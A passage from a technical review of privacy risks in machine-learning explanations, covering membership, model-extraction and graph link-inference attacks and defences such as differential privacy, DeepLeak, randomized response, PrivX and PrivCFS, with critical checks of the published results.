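| Trains a new model on the original's predictions | Disappears, with p-values of 35% and 23% |

The last row is the most serious for an online service, because attackers who can only query a model usually copy it by distillation, which means training a new model on its predictions. The watermark can therefore identify someone who steals the model file but not someone who copies the model through the service.

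Downer and colleagues suggest adding a small secret pattern to the target's class scores, so that a model trained on those scores inherits the pattern. On Amazon Photo, this lowered the p-values to 3.7% and 2.5%. Both are below the 5% level they call significant, but above the 1% threshold they set for verifying ownership. At 2.5%, one in 40 random selections would score at least as well. They tested the method only against copying from predictions. EGSteal also trains on the order of the atoms, which could affect whether a copy inherits the pattern.

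*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a way to detect models trained on a service's explanations. The service slightly alters each counterfactual before releasing it. To test a suspect model, the owner compares the model's average predicted probability on the altered counterfactuals with its average on the originals. If the first average is higher by more than a set margin and the difference is statistically significant, the owner concludes that the suspect model was trained on the released explanations. The test would not detect a copy trained only on the service's predictions.

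## Protecting explanations of tabular and image models

A lender can limit what its explanations leak by training the model differently, altering the explanations or the predictions that accompany them, or controlling who receives explanations and how often. Each measure protects only some assets, so a lender worried about a competitor copying its model needs different measures from a hospital worried about its patients' records.

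### Private training

Operators usually train a model with differential privacy by using DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on every update to the model and then adds noise. The privacy guarantee extends to any explanation that the operator computes from the finished model alone, by what researchers call the post-processing argument.

Let R(D) be the model that private training produces from dataset D, and let g be the explainer. The explanation falls in a set S exactly when the model falls in a set T, which contains every model whose explanation is in S. Therefore

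Pr[g(R(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[R(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(D′) ∈ T] = e^ε × Pr[g(R(D′)) ∈ S]

Suppose that, without Bob's record, training has a 20% chance of producing a model that ranks income as the most important feature for some applicant. At ε = 0.1, the chance with his record is at most about 22%, so an attacker who sees income ranked first learns almost nothing about whether Bob was in the data.

The argument fails if the explainer reads private data again. Many explainers need example records to work out how the model behaves near the applicant whose decision they are explaining. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, call these records the explanation dataset and note that they often come from the training data. Their method protects this dataset separately. Like LIME, it fits a simple linear model around the applicant, but it adds noise at each step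 of the fitting. It also gives distant records little weight, so that one record among m can change the gradient guiding each step by at most 1/m. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the limit they prove on the error is proportional to √n/(mε), where n is the number of features, so doubling the number of records roughly halves it.

Each explanation uses up some of the privacy budget. If a lender gives 100 applicants one explanation each at ε = 0.1, the simplest accounting gives a total of ε = 10, which is very weak protection. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with every explanation. Patel and colleagues use less of the budget by starting each new explanation from one already given to a similar applicant, which takes fewer noisy steps. The lender can eventually compute new explanations entirely from old ones, without using any more of the budget.

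### Explainers that read the training data

Ezzeddine and colleagues tested private training on the brain-signal (EEG) data described earlier, and on Wi-Fi readings that show which building a person is in. The table gives the accuracy of both models and of the membership attack on the EEG model:

| Privacy budget ε | EEG model | Wi-Fi model | Attack with predictions only | Attack with counterfactuals added |
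|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 96% | 100% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 57% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 81% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 82% | 40% | 26% | 43% |

Private training greatly weakened the attack on predictions at privacy budgets (ε) of 5 or less, but counterfactuals restored most of its accuracy at budgets of 3 and 5. At ε = 3, the attack with counterfactuals was slightly more accurate than against the unprotected model. This is probably because the privacy guarantee did not cover the counterfactuals. NICE, the explainer, reads the training data directly and builds each counterfactual from a nearby record with a different outcome.

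Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried to expose fewer people through active learning, which starts with a small sample and repeatedly adds the records the model is least certain about. Combined with private training on the EEG data, it left out 21% to 44% of the records and was about as accurate as private training alone. The records it used were still vulnerable. At ε = 3, the attack missed 54% of them without counterfactuals but only 14% with them. The stated privacy budget also does not cover the choice of records, because that choice depends on the data and the researchers added noise only to the training.

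The counterfactuals changed little. In the EEG data, the average distance from a record to its counterfactual stayed close to 6 at every budget. This offers only limited reassurance when the model makes more errors, because a counterfactual can accurately describe a poor model.

### Private forests and private image models

*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) studies random forests whose trees split the data at random. Only the class label at the end of each branch comes from the training records, so only the labels need noise. To explain a decision, the method selects, from the trees that agree with the forest's answer, those with the best trade-offs between accuracy, coverage and brevity. It then merges their conditions into one list.

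To measure how much privacy changes these lists, Allana and colleagues divide the number of features that appear in both the private and the ordinary explanation by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one list uses income, age and debt and the other uses income, age and occupation, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.87 with 10 trees and from 0.88 to 1 with 1,000 trees. Lists from larger forests overlap more because they include more of the features. The privacy budget had little effect on the overlap, as expected, because the random splits don't depend on the training data. However, the cut-off values in the conditions changed noticeably, and very strict budgets made the explanations less precise.

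A membership attack did no better than guessing against the private forests, but on three of the four datasets it had also failed against the ordinary ones. The attack targeted the forests' predictions, not the explanations, which carry an additional risk. The method selects trees partly by their accuracy on the training records. This means it reads those records again without adding noise, so the post-processing argument no longer applies. Measuring accuracy on public data would solve this problem.

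The forests were also not very accurate to begin with. On the Adult census data, an ordinary forest of 10 trees was right 76% of the time, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

Private training may reduce accuracy less for image models that have already learned from public data. Huang and colleagues privately trained such models further on smaller datasets, and the models stayed accurate. Their membership attacks did little better than guessing, with slight success on CIFAR-10 at looser privacy budgets. The team did not test whether the explanations remained useful. Liu, Wu and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Please Tell Me More*. Oksuz and colleagues reported that private training weakened their attack but could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and its explanations.

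Ordinary ways to reduce overfitting offer no guarantee, and one of them, dropout, can make applicants' records easier to reconstruct, as noted earlier.

### Clipping, masking and noise

An operator can leave the model alone and alter its explanations instead. DeepLeak, the toolkit that Ben Hmida and colleagues built to measure membership leakage, also includes protections. For explainers with adjustable settings, it searches for settings that leak less. For the others, it changes the scores in three steps:

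1. Clip extreme scores to a fixed range.
2. Mask weak scores by setting them to zero.
3. Add random noise.

If three features have scores of 5.0, 0.8 and 0.1, clipping at 2 gives 2.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Masking scores below 0.3 then gives 2.0, 0.8 and 0, and adding noise might give 2.1, 0.6 and −0.1. The user can still see which feature matters most, but the attacker can no longer see the unusually large score or the faint one. In tests on traffic signs, clipping and noise alone protected explanations about as well as all three steps.

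The table shows the share of members that the attack found on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Explainer | No protection | DeepLeak | Private training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Deconvolution | 48.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| SHAP | 11.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.4% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
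| Anchors | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

Private training did little to protect ProtoDash, which explains predictions by showing examples from a dataset, so its output depends on more than the model. The result for Anchors is harder to explain, but the privacy budget of ε = 10 was too loose to rule it out. At ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.27% of members, but at ε = 10 the limit is above 99.9%. The attack may also partly recognise different kinds of image, as discussed earlier, which private training would not prevent.

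Ben Hmida and colleagues report that DeepLeak reduces leakage by 46.5% to 95%, though their detailed results show reductions of 54% to 100%. They also report an average utility loss of at most 3.3%, but this figure doesn't show whether the explanations still identify the features the model used. They measure utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so an explainer that gave everyone the same explanation would get a perfect score. Most explanations improved by this measure, partly because of the added noise, and the 3.3% is the average loss among those that got worse.

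The reductions in leakage may also be overstated, because the attacker did not adapt to the defense. DeepLeak tests each setting against an existing attack model and favors the settings where that model does badly. Ben Hmida and colleagues don't describe training a new attack model on the altered explanations. A real attacker could apply the same clipping, masking and noise to a shadow model's explanations and learn what still distinguishes members. DeepLeak has no formal guarantee, and it was not tested against reconstruction or copying.

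Altering explanations has done little against at least one copying attack. In *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a surrogate on a service's explanations as well as its predictions. Oksuz and colleagues report that perturbing the explanations changed the surrogate's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on house numbers (SVHN) and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The altered explanations may have kept most of the information useful for copying the model, or the original explanations may have added only a point or two of accuracy, in which case even removing them would have had little effect.

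### Protecting the explained person

None of these tests shows that Nadia's own record is safe. An operator could apply differential privacy to the explainer's input, but must first decide which differences between applicants to hide. Suppose the toy lender wants to hide income differences of up to £5,000. A £5,000 difference changes the SHAP score for income by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, so at ε = 1 the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale of 0.1. Someone who calculated Nadia's income from the noisy score would typically be off by about £5,000. Hiding differences of up to £200,000 would require noise with a scale of 4, much larger than her actual score of 0.3.

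*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that the noise has another drawback, since it gives the same person a different explanation each time. Nadia might reasonably wonder which is right. An attacker who obtained 25 versions could average them and reduce the typical error from £5,000 to roughly £1,000. The lender could prevent this by saving the first noisy report and returning it every time, but it would then have to keep that report secure.

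Few defences exist against inferring a sensitive attribute from an explanation, according to *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One method it describes limits how confident a reader can become about the attribute by changing the algorithm's decisions as well as its reports. Some people could therefore receive a different decision.

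### Private counterfactuals

A service can also add noise while training the network that generates its counterfactuals. In *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a model harder to copy. The target model predicted whether house prices in an area were above or below the median, so a copy that guessed would agree with it about 50% of the time.

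| Noise in the counterfactual generator | Agreement after 50 queries | Agreement after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 72% |

With the strongest noise, the copy was useless after 50 queries but had lost only eight percentage points by 1,000. The same noise damaged the counterfactuals much more, cutting the average increase in the predicted probability of the desired outcome from 0.488 to 0.055. If the toy lender worked this way, an applicant with a 20% predicted chance of approval would reach about 69% by following the ordinary advice. An applicant who followed the private advice would reach only 25.5%, and the lender would probably refuse them again.

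The private counterfactuals also resembled real records less. Their realism score, for which lower is better, rose from 0.113 to 1.116.

Adding noise to the target model as well made it even harder to copy. With a noise level of 0.5 in the model, the highest agreement between the copy and the target was 75% with ordinary counterfactuals and about 71% with private ones. But differential privacy guarantees protection only for the generator's training records. Copying became harder because the counterfactuals and the model became less precise, and a better attack might recover some of the lost agreement.

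### Altering the predictions

MemGuard defends against membership inference by adding noise to the probabilities a model returns so that they mislead the attacker's classifier. It leaves the explanations unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested MemGuard against the image-altering attack described earlier. The attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, according to Oksuz and colleagues.

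Oksuz and colleagues attribute this to the unprotected explanations, which the attacker can still use to choose which pixels to alter. The attack's many queries probably matter too, because MemGuard disguises individual sets of probabilities, while the attack tracks how confidence changes across a series of altered images. A similar attack without explanations had also worked well on unprotected models. The result therefore shows that MemGuard fails against this attack, but not how much of the remaining leakage comes from the explanations.

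*TIER* (2026) proposes a defence specifically against such attacks. The defence adds a penalty during training to make the model respond the same way to these alterations whether or not an image was in the training data.

Some explanations undo the noise added to predictions. If the toy lender adds noise to an applicant's score but publishes exact SHAP contributions, anyone who knows the base value can add the contributions to it and get the true score. An operator that releases both predictions and explanations should therefore test them together.

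### Query limits and stored reports

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. A limit of 20 explanations per account would seriously hinder MEGEX, which used millions of queries to copy an image model. It would not protect a linear model that an attacker can copy from one exact counterfactual, or stop an attacker who needs only one counterfactual to test whether Bob was in the training data.

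Attackers can also spread their queries across accounts. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would take 50 accounts at 20 queries each. Checking each customer's identity makes it harder to open many accounts, and checking the submitted data would make it harder to invent applicants. But a public service that lets people explore hypothetical changes can't easily check the data they submit.

Detection systems such as PRADA look for suspicious patterns in a customer's queries, but they are also weak when each account sends only a few. Aïvodji and colleagues noted that copying a model from a few counterfactuals can look like ordinary use, especially if the attacker submits realistic records.

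Query limits don't help once someone steals Nadia's report. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating reports as sensitive data by encrypting them, restricting and logging access, and limiting how long the service keeps them. A lender that issues 1,000 reports a month would expose 84,000 to a thief if it kept them for seven years, but only 3,000 if it kept them for three months. Deleting the lender's copy doesn't remove one that Nadia has emailed to a broker. These security measures are standard, and researchers have recommended them for explanations without measuring how much leakage they prevent.

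Publishing a global explainer removes most of these controls. Oksuz and colleagues report that such an explainer can reveal more about who was in the training data than the model it approximates does. The operator therefore needs to test it before release.

| Route to the explanation | Protections that can help | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Released on query | Private training for training records; altered explanations; query limits and detection | The model, if an attack needs few queries or uses many accounts |
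| Derived by the attacker | Private training for training records; altered predictions; query limits | The model; altering or withholding the official explanations has no effect |
| Leaked from another user | Noise added before the service stores a report; encryption, access controls and deletion | Copies that users share; the explained person's record, if the report is precise |
| Privileged access | Restricted access to training data and internal scores; audit logs | Anything that authorised staff or auditors can see |
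| Published global explainer | Private training of both the model and the explainer; privacy tests before release | The published decision rules, which the operator cannot reliably withdraw |

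## Protecting explanations of graph models

An operator who explains a graph model has to protect links as well as records, and a single link can affect the explanations for many people. The operator can add noise to each finished explanation, or to the graph before computing any explanations. A more recent method draws each explanation at random from a public list.

### Randomly flipping the marks

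Olatunji, Funke and colleagues tested a defence against their own link attacks. It uses randomized response, a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which each respondent secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully. No single answer then proves anything. Here the answers are the 0s and 1s of a hard mask. The service publishes a 1 for a feature with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1) if the true mark is 1

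1 / (e^ε + 1) if the true mark is 0

At ε = 1, an important feature stays marked 73% of the time, and an unimportant one is wrongly marked 27% of the time. As ε approaches 0, both probabilities approach 50%, so the published mask becomes increasingly random.

Each published mark can change an attacker's odds by a factor of at most e^ε. In the worst case, adding or removing one link changes all d marks in an explanation, and the factors multiply to e^(dε), which makes the guarantee for the whole explanation dε. Cora has 1,433 features, so ε = 0.0001 per feature gives a very strict total of 0.14.

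At this setting, the AUC of ExplainSim, the attack that compares explanations, fell from 0.871 to 0.56 on Cora. The noise seemed to do little damage to the explanations, which kept 75% of the original marks, while faithfulness fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

### A mismatch in the published figures

The published formula can't produce the 75%, because it keeps only half of the marks when ε is close to 0. The figures almost exactly fit a different mechanism, which leaves each feature's value unchanged with probability 1 − q and otherwise redraws it as a 1 (marked) with probability q, where q = 1/(e^ε + 1). An important feature then keeps its mark with probability 1 − q + q², and an unimportant one gains a mark with probability q².

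Olatunji and colleagues also report the entropy of the noisy masks. For a hard mask, entropy is the logarithm of the number of marked features, so it provides a second check. The original masks had an entropy of 1.83, which corresponds to about six marked features.

| ε per feature | Marks kept: reported | Marks kept: published formula | Marks kept: other mechanism | Entropy: reported | Entropy: published formula | Entropy: other mechanism |
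|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.91 | 6.57 | 5.89 |
| 0.4 | 76.5% | 59.9% | 76.0% | 5.49 | 6.36 | 5.46 |
| 1 | 80.1% | 73.1% | 80.3% | 4.73 | 5.96 | 4.68 |

The results for CoraML, which has 300 features, show the same pattern. At the smallest ε, the reported entropy is 4.53. The other mechanism predicts 4.49, and the published formula predicts 5.01.

This is arithmetic on published tables, so it suggests what the experiment did but doesn't prove it. Olatunji and colleagues have released code with a command that runs the defence, so other researchers can check.

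If the experiment did use the other mechanism, its guarantee is much weaker than 0.14. Since q is at most 1/2, an important feature is always at least three times as likely as an unimportant one to get a published mark (75% against 25% when q is 1/2). The privacy loss per mark is therefore at least ln 3, or about 1.1, however small ε is. The formula in OpenDP's *make_randomized_response_bitvec*, the specification of a function in an open-source privacy library, gives the same ln 3 per bit when the function randomizes half of the bits. It also reflects that two lists with at most m ones each can differ in at most 2m places. For explanations with at most six marks, the total would be 12 × ln 3 = 13.2, which allows the attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 531,000.

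The defence still worked against ExplainSim because false marks far outnumbered real ones. At the smallest ε, the other mechanism would mark about 360 of Cora's 1,433 features, with only four or five coming from the original explanation. Two unrelated explanations would share about 91 marks by chance, give or take nine. Two explanations that originally marked the same six features would share only 1.5 more on average, too small a difference for the attacker to notice.

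The noise obscures the explanation for the user as well as the attacker. Only about one in 80 marked features would come from the original explanation rather than the noise. The faithfulness score doesn't show this, because the test keeps the true value of every marked feature, and an explanation that marks a quarter of all features preserves much of the input. On Cora, faithfulness was even slightly higher at ε = 0.0001 than at ε = 1 (0.84 against 0.81), although the smaller ε adds far more noise. Olatunji and colleagues acknowledge that judging the usefulness of noisy explanations would take separate studies for each application.

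For explanations with continuous scores, they suggest tossing a coin for each score and replacing the score with a random number if the coin lands tails. This variant has no differential privacy guarantee, because the scores that aren't replaced are exact. Suppose Ana's score for a feature would be 0.3172 if she were friends with Ben and 0.3168 if she weren't. An attacker who can work out both values and sees 0.3172 can be almost certain that they are friends.

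### Reversing Gaussian noise

The usual way to protect continuous scores is to add Gaussian noise to each one, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ/ε

where Δ is the largest change in the explanation that the guarantee is meant to hide. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise is about as large as Δ at ε = 5 and 48 times as large at ε = 0.1.

In May 2026, Sahoo and colleagues published PrivX, an attack on explanations with this kind of noise. It uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. To train one, a developer adds Gaussian noise to images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. The network can then produce an image by starting from pure noise and reversing the steps. Sahoo and colleagues observed that adding Gaussian noise for privacy resembles a single noise-adding step in a diffusion model, so a similar network might be able to undo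 it.

The attack works as follows:

1. Estimate the amount of privacy noise, either from a published ε or from how much the explanations vary, and find the diffusion step with the same amount of noise.
2. Fill a table with random numbers, one for each pair of nodes. This is the first guess at the graph.
3. Give the network the table and the noisy explanations. It predicts which part of the table is noise and removes some of it.
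4. Repeat for every earlier step, then convert each number to a probability and accept the pairs above 50% as links.

The network removes noise from the guessed graph, using the explanations only as a guide. A privacy mechanism resembles a diffusion step, except that it adds noise without shrinking the original signal.

These are some of the AUCs at ε = 5 for two types of target model, the graph convolutional network (GCN) described earlier and GraphSAGE, which also averages neighbours' numbers.

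| Graph | Homophily | ExplainSim: gradients, GCN | PrivX: gradients, GCN | PrivX: gradients, GraphSAGE | PrivX: GNNExplainer, GCN | PrivX: GNNExplainer, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.534 | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.836 | 0.774 |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 0.510 | 0.801 | 0.666 | 0.897 | 0.685 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.710 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.65 | 0.477 | 0.558 | 0.652 | 0.515 | 0.645 |
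| Chameleon | 0.23 | 0.503 | 0.648 | 0.741 | 0.586 | 0.800 |
| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.524 | 0.819 | 0.755 | 0.483 | 0.751 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.493 | 0.570 | 0.622 | 0.512 | 0.601 |

With the noise, ExplainSim did no better than guessing, but PrivX still found a signal on most graphs. In Sahoo and colleagues' results, GCN leaked more than GraphSAGE with all four explainers on Cora and with three of the four on CiteSeer, which contradicts their statement that GraphSAGE leaks more on every dataset.

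At ε = 0.1, PrivX did little better than guessing. Sahoo and colleagues recommend a budget of 0.5 or less. At 0.5, the noise is still almost ten times as large as Δ. They say very small budgets make the explanations useless, but they didn't measure how useful the explanations are at the budgets they recommend.

### What the attacker needs for training

The diffusion network has to learn from graphs whose links the attacker already knows. Sahoo and colleagues cut each graph into neighbourhoods of 32, 64 or 128 nodes and used between 20% and 80% of these for training and the rest for testing, so the network learned from other parts of the graph it was attacking. ExplainSim does not train on known links, so some of PrivX's advantage may come from those links rather than from its ability to remove noise.

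The split between training and test data may also have helped the attack. Sahoo and colleagues checked for duplicate neighbourhoods, but two different neighbourhoods can still share many nodes and links, so the network may have seen some of the test links in training. They also built each neighbourhood by starting at one node and following real links outwards. An attacker who couldn't see the graph would not know which people to group together.

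The attack worked almost as well without knowing the exact amount of noise. On Cora with GNNExplainer, its average precision (a measure of how well it ranks real links above false ones, where guessing scores about 0.5 here) was 0.775 with the correct privacy budget ε and 0.740 with an estimate that was off by 100%. It fell further, to 0.673, when the attacker saw only a quarter of the explanations. Releasing fewer explanations would therefore do more to stop the attack than keeping ε secret.

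The explanations may also add little to what the features already reveal. Sahoo and colleagues ran the same attack on noisy features, without any explanations, and called it PrivF. At ε = 5, its AUC was 0.853 on Cora, 0.912 on CiteSeer and 0.863 on IMDB. It beat the best PrivX result on five of the seven graphs. Olatunji and colleagues imagine a company where the attacker supplied the features and has exact copies of them. Such an attacker might learn little more from noisy explanations, although no experiment combined exact features with noisy explanations.

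### Why the ranking of explainers changed

Without noise, gradients leaked far more than GNNExplainer explanations on Cora. The ExplainSim attack had an AUC of 0.984 with gradients and 0.537 with GNNExplainer. With noise at ε = 5, the PrivX attack did better with GNNExplainer than with gradients. Using a GCN, its AUC was 0.836 with GNNExplainer and 0.736 with gradients.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to averaging. They argue that because GNNExplainer and GraphLIME combine information from a node's neighbours, the signal is stronger relative to the noise. By their formula, 16 neighbours would make the signal-to-noise ratio four times as high. But the service adds the noise after the explainer runs, so averaging inside the explainer can't cancel it. Sahoo and colleagues also say a gradient depends only on a node's own features, but in a network with several layers it includes terms for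 the neighbours too.

Another possible explanation is the size of the scores. If the service adds the same amount of noise to every explainer's output, the noise obscures larger scores less. With noise of scale 1, an attacker could often detect a difference of 3 between two people's scores but not a difference of 0.03. Sahoo and colleagues don't report how large each explainer's scores were.

Their version of GNNExplainer was probably also more informative than the one Olatunji and colleagues attacked, which gave almost every feature the same score. Using only the features their version ranked highest, the GCN labeled 98% of Cora's papers correctly, compared with 34% using the features ranked highest by gradients.

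The two sets of experiments also used different attacks and networks of different depths, and Sahoo and colleagues didn't run PrivX on exact explanations, so it's unclear whether the noise itself changed the ranking. The new ranking also doesn't hold on CiteSeer with a GCN, where GraphLIME leaked less than gradients (0.665 against 0.801).

Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless advise operators of homophilic graphs to prefer gradients at any privacy budget. This advice could be dangerous when the budget is very loose, because nearly exact gradients would reveal the links to anyone who compared them.

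### Inferring links from homophily

An attack can reach a high AUC against noisy explanations even when the differential privacy guarantee holds. The guarantee for a single link limits how much removing that link can change the output, but an attacker may still be able to infer the link from the rest of the graph.

Suppose a network has 1,000 people in 50 groups of 20, and 30% of pairs within a group are friends, compared with 0.1% of pairs from different groups. If noisy explanations reveal who belongs to which group, an attacker can guess that people in the same group are friends. This rule has an AUC of 0.92. For two people in the same group, the attacker's estimate of the probability that they are friends rises from 0.7% to 30%.

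Suppose Ana and Ben are in the same group and end their friendship. The explanations still reveal the group, and the attacker still gives them a 30% chance of being friends. The explanations reveal almost nothing about this link, so they can satisfy a strict guarantee for single links even though they help the attacker guess many links in the network.

To stop this kind of inference, an operator would have to hide the groups, and accurate predictions may depend on them. The operator could instead protect each person's whole set of links, but this takes much more noise and still wouldn't hide what a person's known attributes reveal. If an attacker already knows which school someone attended, for example, no change to the explanations can take that information away.

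Testing the guarantee itself requires comparing the explanations from two graphs that differ in only one link, which PrivX doesn't do. Its results still matter to people who want to keep their friendships secret, because these people care whether an attacker can guess a friendship, not only whether that friendship caused the leak.

### Explaining many people uses up the budget

Sahoo and colleagues set the noise separately for each node's explanation, so a privacy budget of ε = 5 covers only one explanation. But one link can affect many explanations, and an attacker who sees them all can combine what they reveal.

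Suppose Ana and Ben are friends, and everyone in their network has ten friends, with no overlap between the circles. In a two-layer model, their friendship can affect the explanations for both of them and for their 18 other friends. Releasing all 20 explanations at ε = 5 gives a total budget of 100 for this link under the simplest accounting. In a three-layer model, like those that Sahoo and colleagues attacked, the friendship can affect the explanations for another 162 people, which raises the total to 910 for 182 explanations.

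More careful accounting for Gaussian noise gives a lower total, but it is still well above 100. The service would need noise about 13.5 (√182) times as large for all 182 explanations together to protect the link as well as a single explanation does at ε = 5.

The total privacy budget for randomized response also grows with the number of explanations, from 0.14 for one to about 2.9 for 20. People with many links are harder to protect because their links affect more explanations. An operator who quotes a privacy budget for a graph model should therefore state whether it covers one explanation or the whole release.

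### Adding noise before explaining

An operator can avoid this accumulation by adding noise to the graph first and computing every explanation from the noisy graph. By the post-processing argument, the explanations can't reveal more about the true links than the noisy graph does, as long as the service doesn't use the original graph again. *Where Privacy Belongs*, published in September 2026, compares this approach with adding noise afterwards.

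The comparison uses counterfactual explanations, which identify the links to delete from a graph, or the features of a node to hide, to change the model's prediction. For example, a platform might tell a user that it would not have flagged her account as suspicious without her links to two other accounts.

Noise in the graph can make such advice wrong. The model may classify the user differently on the noisy graph before the explainer changes anything. The explainer may also find a change that alters the prediction on the noisy graph but not on the real one. *Where Privacy Belongs* argues that both problems mainly affect borderline cases, where a small change to the graph can alter the prediction and people often have the most reason to ask for advice. Its results support this for randomized response on the graph's links, but Gaussian noise changed the model's prediction more often for randomly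 chosen papers than for borderline ones.

Adding noise afterwards avoids both problems, because the explainer works on the true graph. But it is hard to decide how much noise to add, because the explainer finds its answer by gradually adjusting a mask of scores, and removing one link can make this search reach a completely different solution.

*Where Privacy Belongs* examines the common shortcut of assuming that one link can change each score by at most 1. Noise calibrated to a change of that size gives an advertised privacy budget of 7.2 per score. The researchers added or removed single links, ran the explainer again and measured how much the scores changed. On 8% to 9% of the 1,500 pairs of graphs, the explainer's search found a different solution. The changed link's score moved by up to 10.3 on Cora, and the whole list of scores moved by a distance of up to 104.6.

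Under the formula for Gaussian noise, the budget grows in proportion to this distance. The real budget for Cora was therefore as high as 104.6 × 7.2 = 753. For CiteSeer, the distance was 35.5 and the budget was 256. These figures come from a sample of pairs, so the worst case could be higher.

As with membership attacks, the leak was small on average but large in a few cases. An ideal attacker trying to tell the two graphs apart had a mean AUC of 0.54, because more than nine in ten pairs gave identical explanations. But on about 8% of the pairs, the AUC was above 0.8, and in the worst cases the attacker could always tell the graphs apart from the score of the changed link.

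### Drawing an explanation from a public list

*Where Privacy Belongs* proposes a method called PrivCFS, which doesn't have to predict how the explainer will react to a missing link. It replaces the search with a random draw from a fixed list:

1. Publish a snapshot containing some of the graph's links.
2. Take up to 12 of the person's links from the snapshot and up to 12 of their features.
3. List every combination of at most two links and three features. A full list has 23,621 candidates, including the option of changing nothing.
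4. Test each candidate on the private graph and give it a score.
5. Draw one candidate at random, favouring those with high scores.

The list depends only on public information, so it reveals nothing new. If a link in the snapshot no longer exists, deleting it has no effect, and the candidate stays on the list.

A candidate that changes the prediction gets the score

u = 0.7 + 0.2 × (1 − s/5) + 0.1 × r

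where s is the number of links and features it removes and r is the share of its links that exist in the private graph. Changing nothing scores 0.2, and every other candidate scores 0. Deleting one real link and changing the prediction therefore scores 0.7 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.96.

The draw uses the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. It selects candidate S with probability

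P(S) = e^(εu(S)/2) / Σ e^(εu(S′)/2)

where the sum covers every candidate S′ on the list. Suppose a list has 1,000 candidates, of which 100 change the prediction and score 0.9 while the other 900 score 0. At ε = 8, each successful candidate has a weight of 36.6 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the draw has an 80% chance of picking a successful one. At ε = 1, the weight of a successful candidate is only 1.57, and the chance falls to 15%.

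The privacy proof uses the fact that every score lies between 0 and 1, so adding or removing one link can change a score by at most 1. The numerator and denominator of the fraction then each change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of any explanation changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The proof works for any model, however unpredictably its output changes when a link disappears. It covers the whole explanation and needs no extra allowance δ, but it assumes that the model and the features are public. If the operator trained the model on the private links, publishing it would be a separate leak.

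### How often the private advice works

The researchers tested PrivCFS on randomly chosen papers and on borderline papers, where the model's top two classes were nearly tied. The table shows how often the suggested change altered the prediction. "Best on the list" is the success rate without any random draw.

| Dataset | Papers explained | Links in the snapshot | Best on the list | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
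|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Random | 50% | 16.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| Cora | Random | 70% | 25.0% | 12.3% | 21.3% |
| Cora | Borderline | 50% | 50.0% | 32.8% | 48.4% |
| Cora | Borderline | 70% | 63.3% | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| CiteSeer | Random | 50% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| CiteSeer | Random | 70% | 22.9% | 12.8% | 21.9% |
| CiteSeer | Borderline | 50% | 36.7% | 19.9% | 34.8% |
| CiteSeer | Borderline | 70% | 56.7% | 31.4% | 53.4% |

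At ε = 8, the random draw keeps 83% to 97% of the success rate that the short list allows, so *Where Privacy Belongs* describes privacy noise as the part of the method that reduces success least. But the short list is also there to protect privacy, and it lowers the success rate too. An explainer without privacy succeeded for all of the random papers on Cora and 96% of those on CiteSeer, while PrivCFS, with half of the links public, gave working advice for about one in seven.

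The results were better on a network of 15,000 papers, where 96% of the suggestions worked at ε = 8. But that test covered only ten papers, and the model's predictions for those ten were so uncertain that almost any change might have altered them.

Borderline papers did much better than random ones, but explaining only borderline cases would leak information, because whether a case is borderline depends on the private links. An operator could instead choose people by public criteria, or use part of the privacy budget for the selection.

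The comparison with other methods on Cora is less favourable to PrivCFS than the paper suggests:

| Method | Random papers: advice works | Random papers: noise changed the prediction | Borderline papers: advice works | Borderline papers: noise changed the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the graph, ε = 7.2 | 63% | 81% | 67% | 73% |
| Randomized response on the graph, ε = 7.2 | 98% | 6% | 63% | 60% |
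| Noise on the finished mask, without a valid guarantee | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PrivCFS with half of the links public, ε = 8 | 14% | 0% | 48% | 0% |

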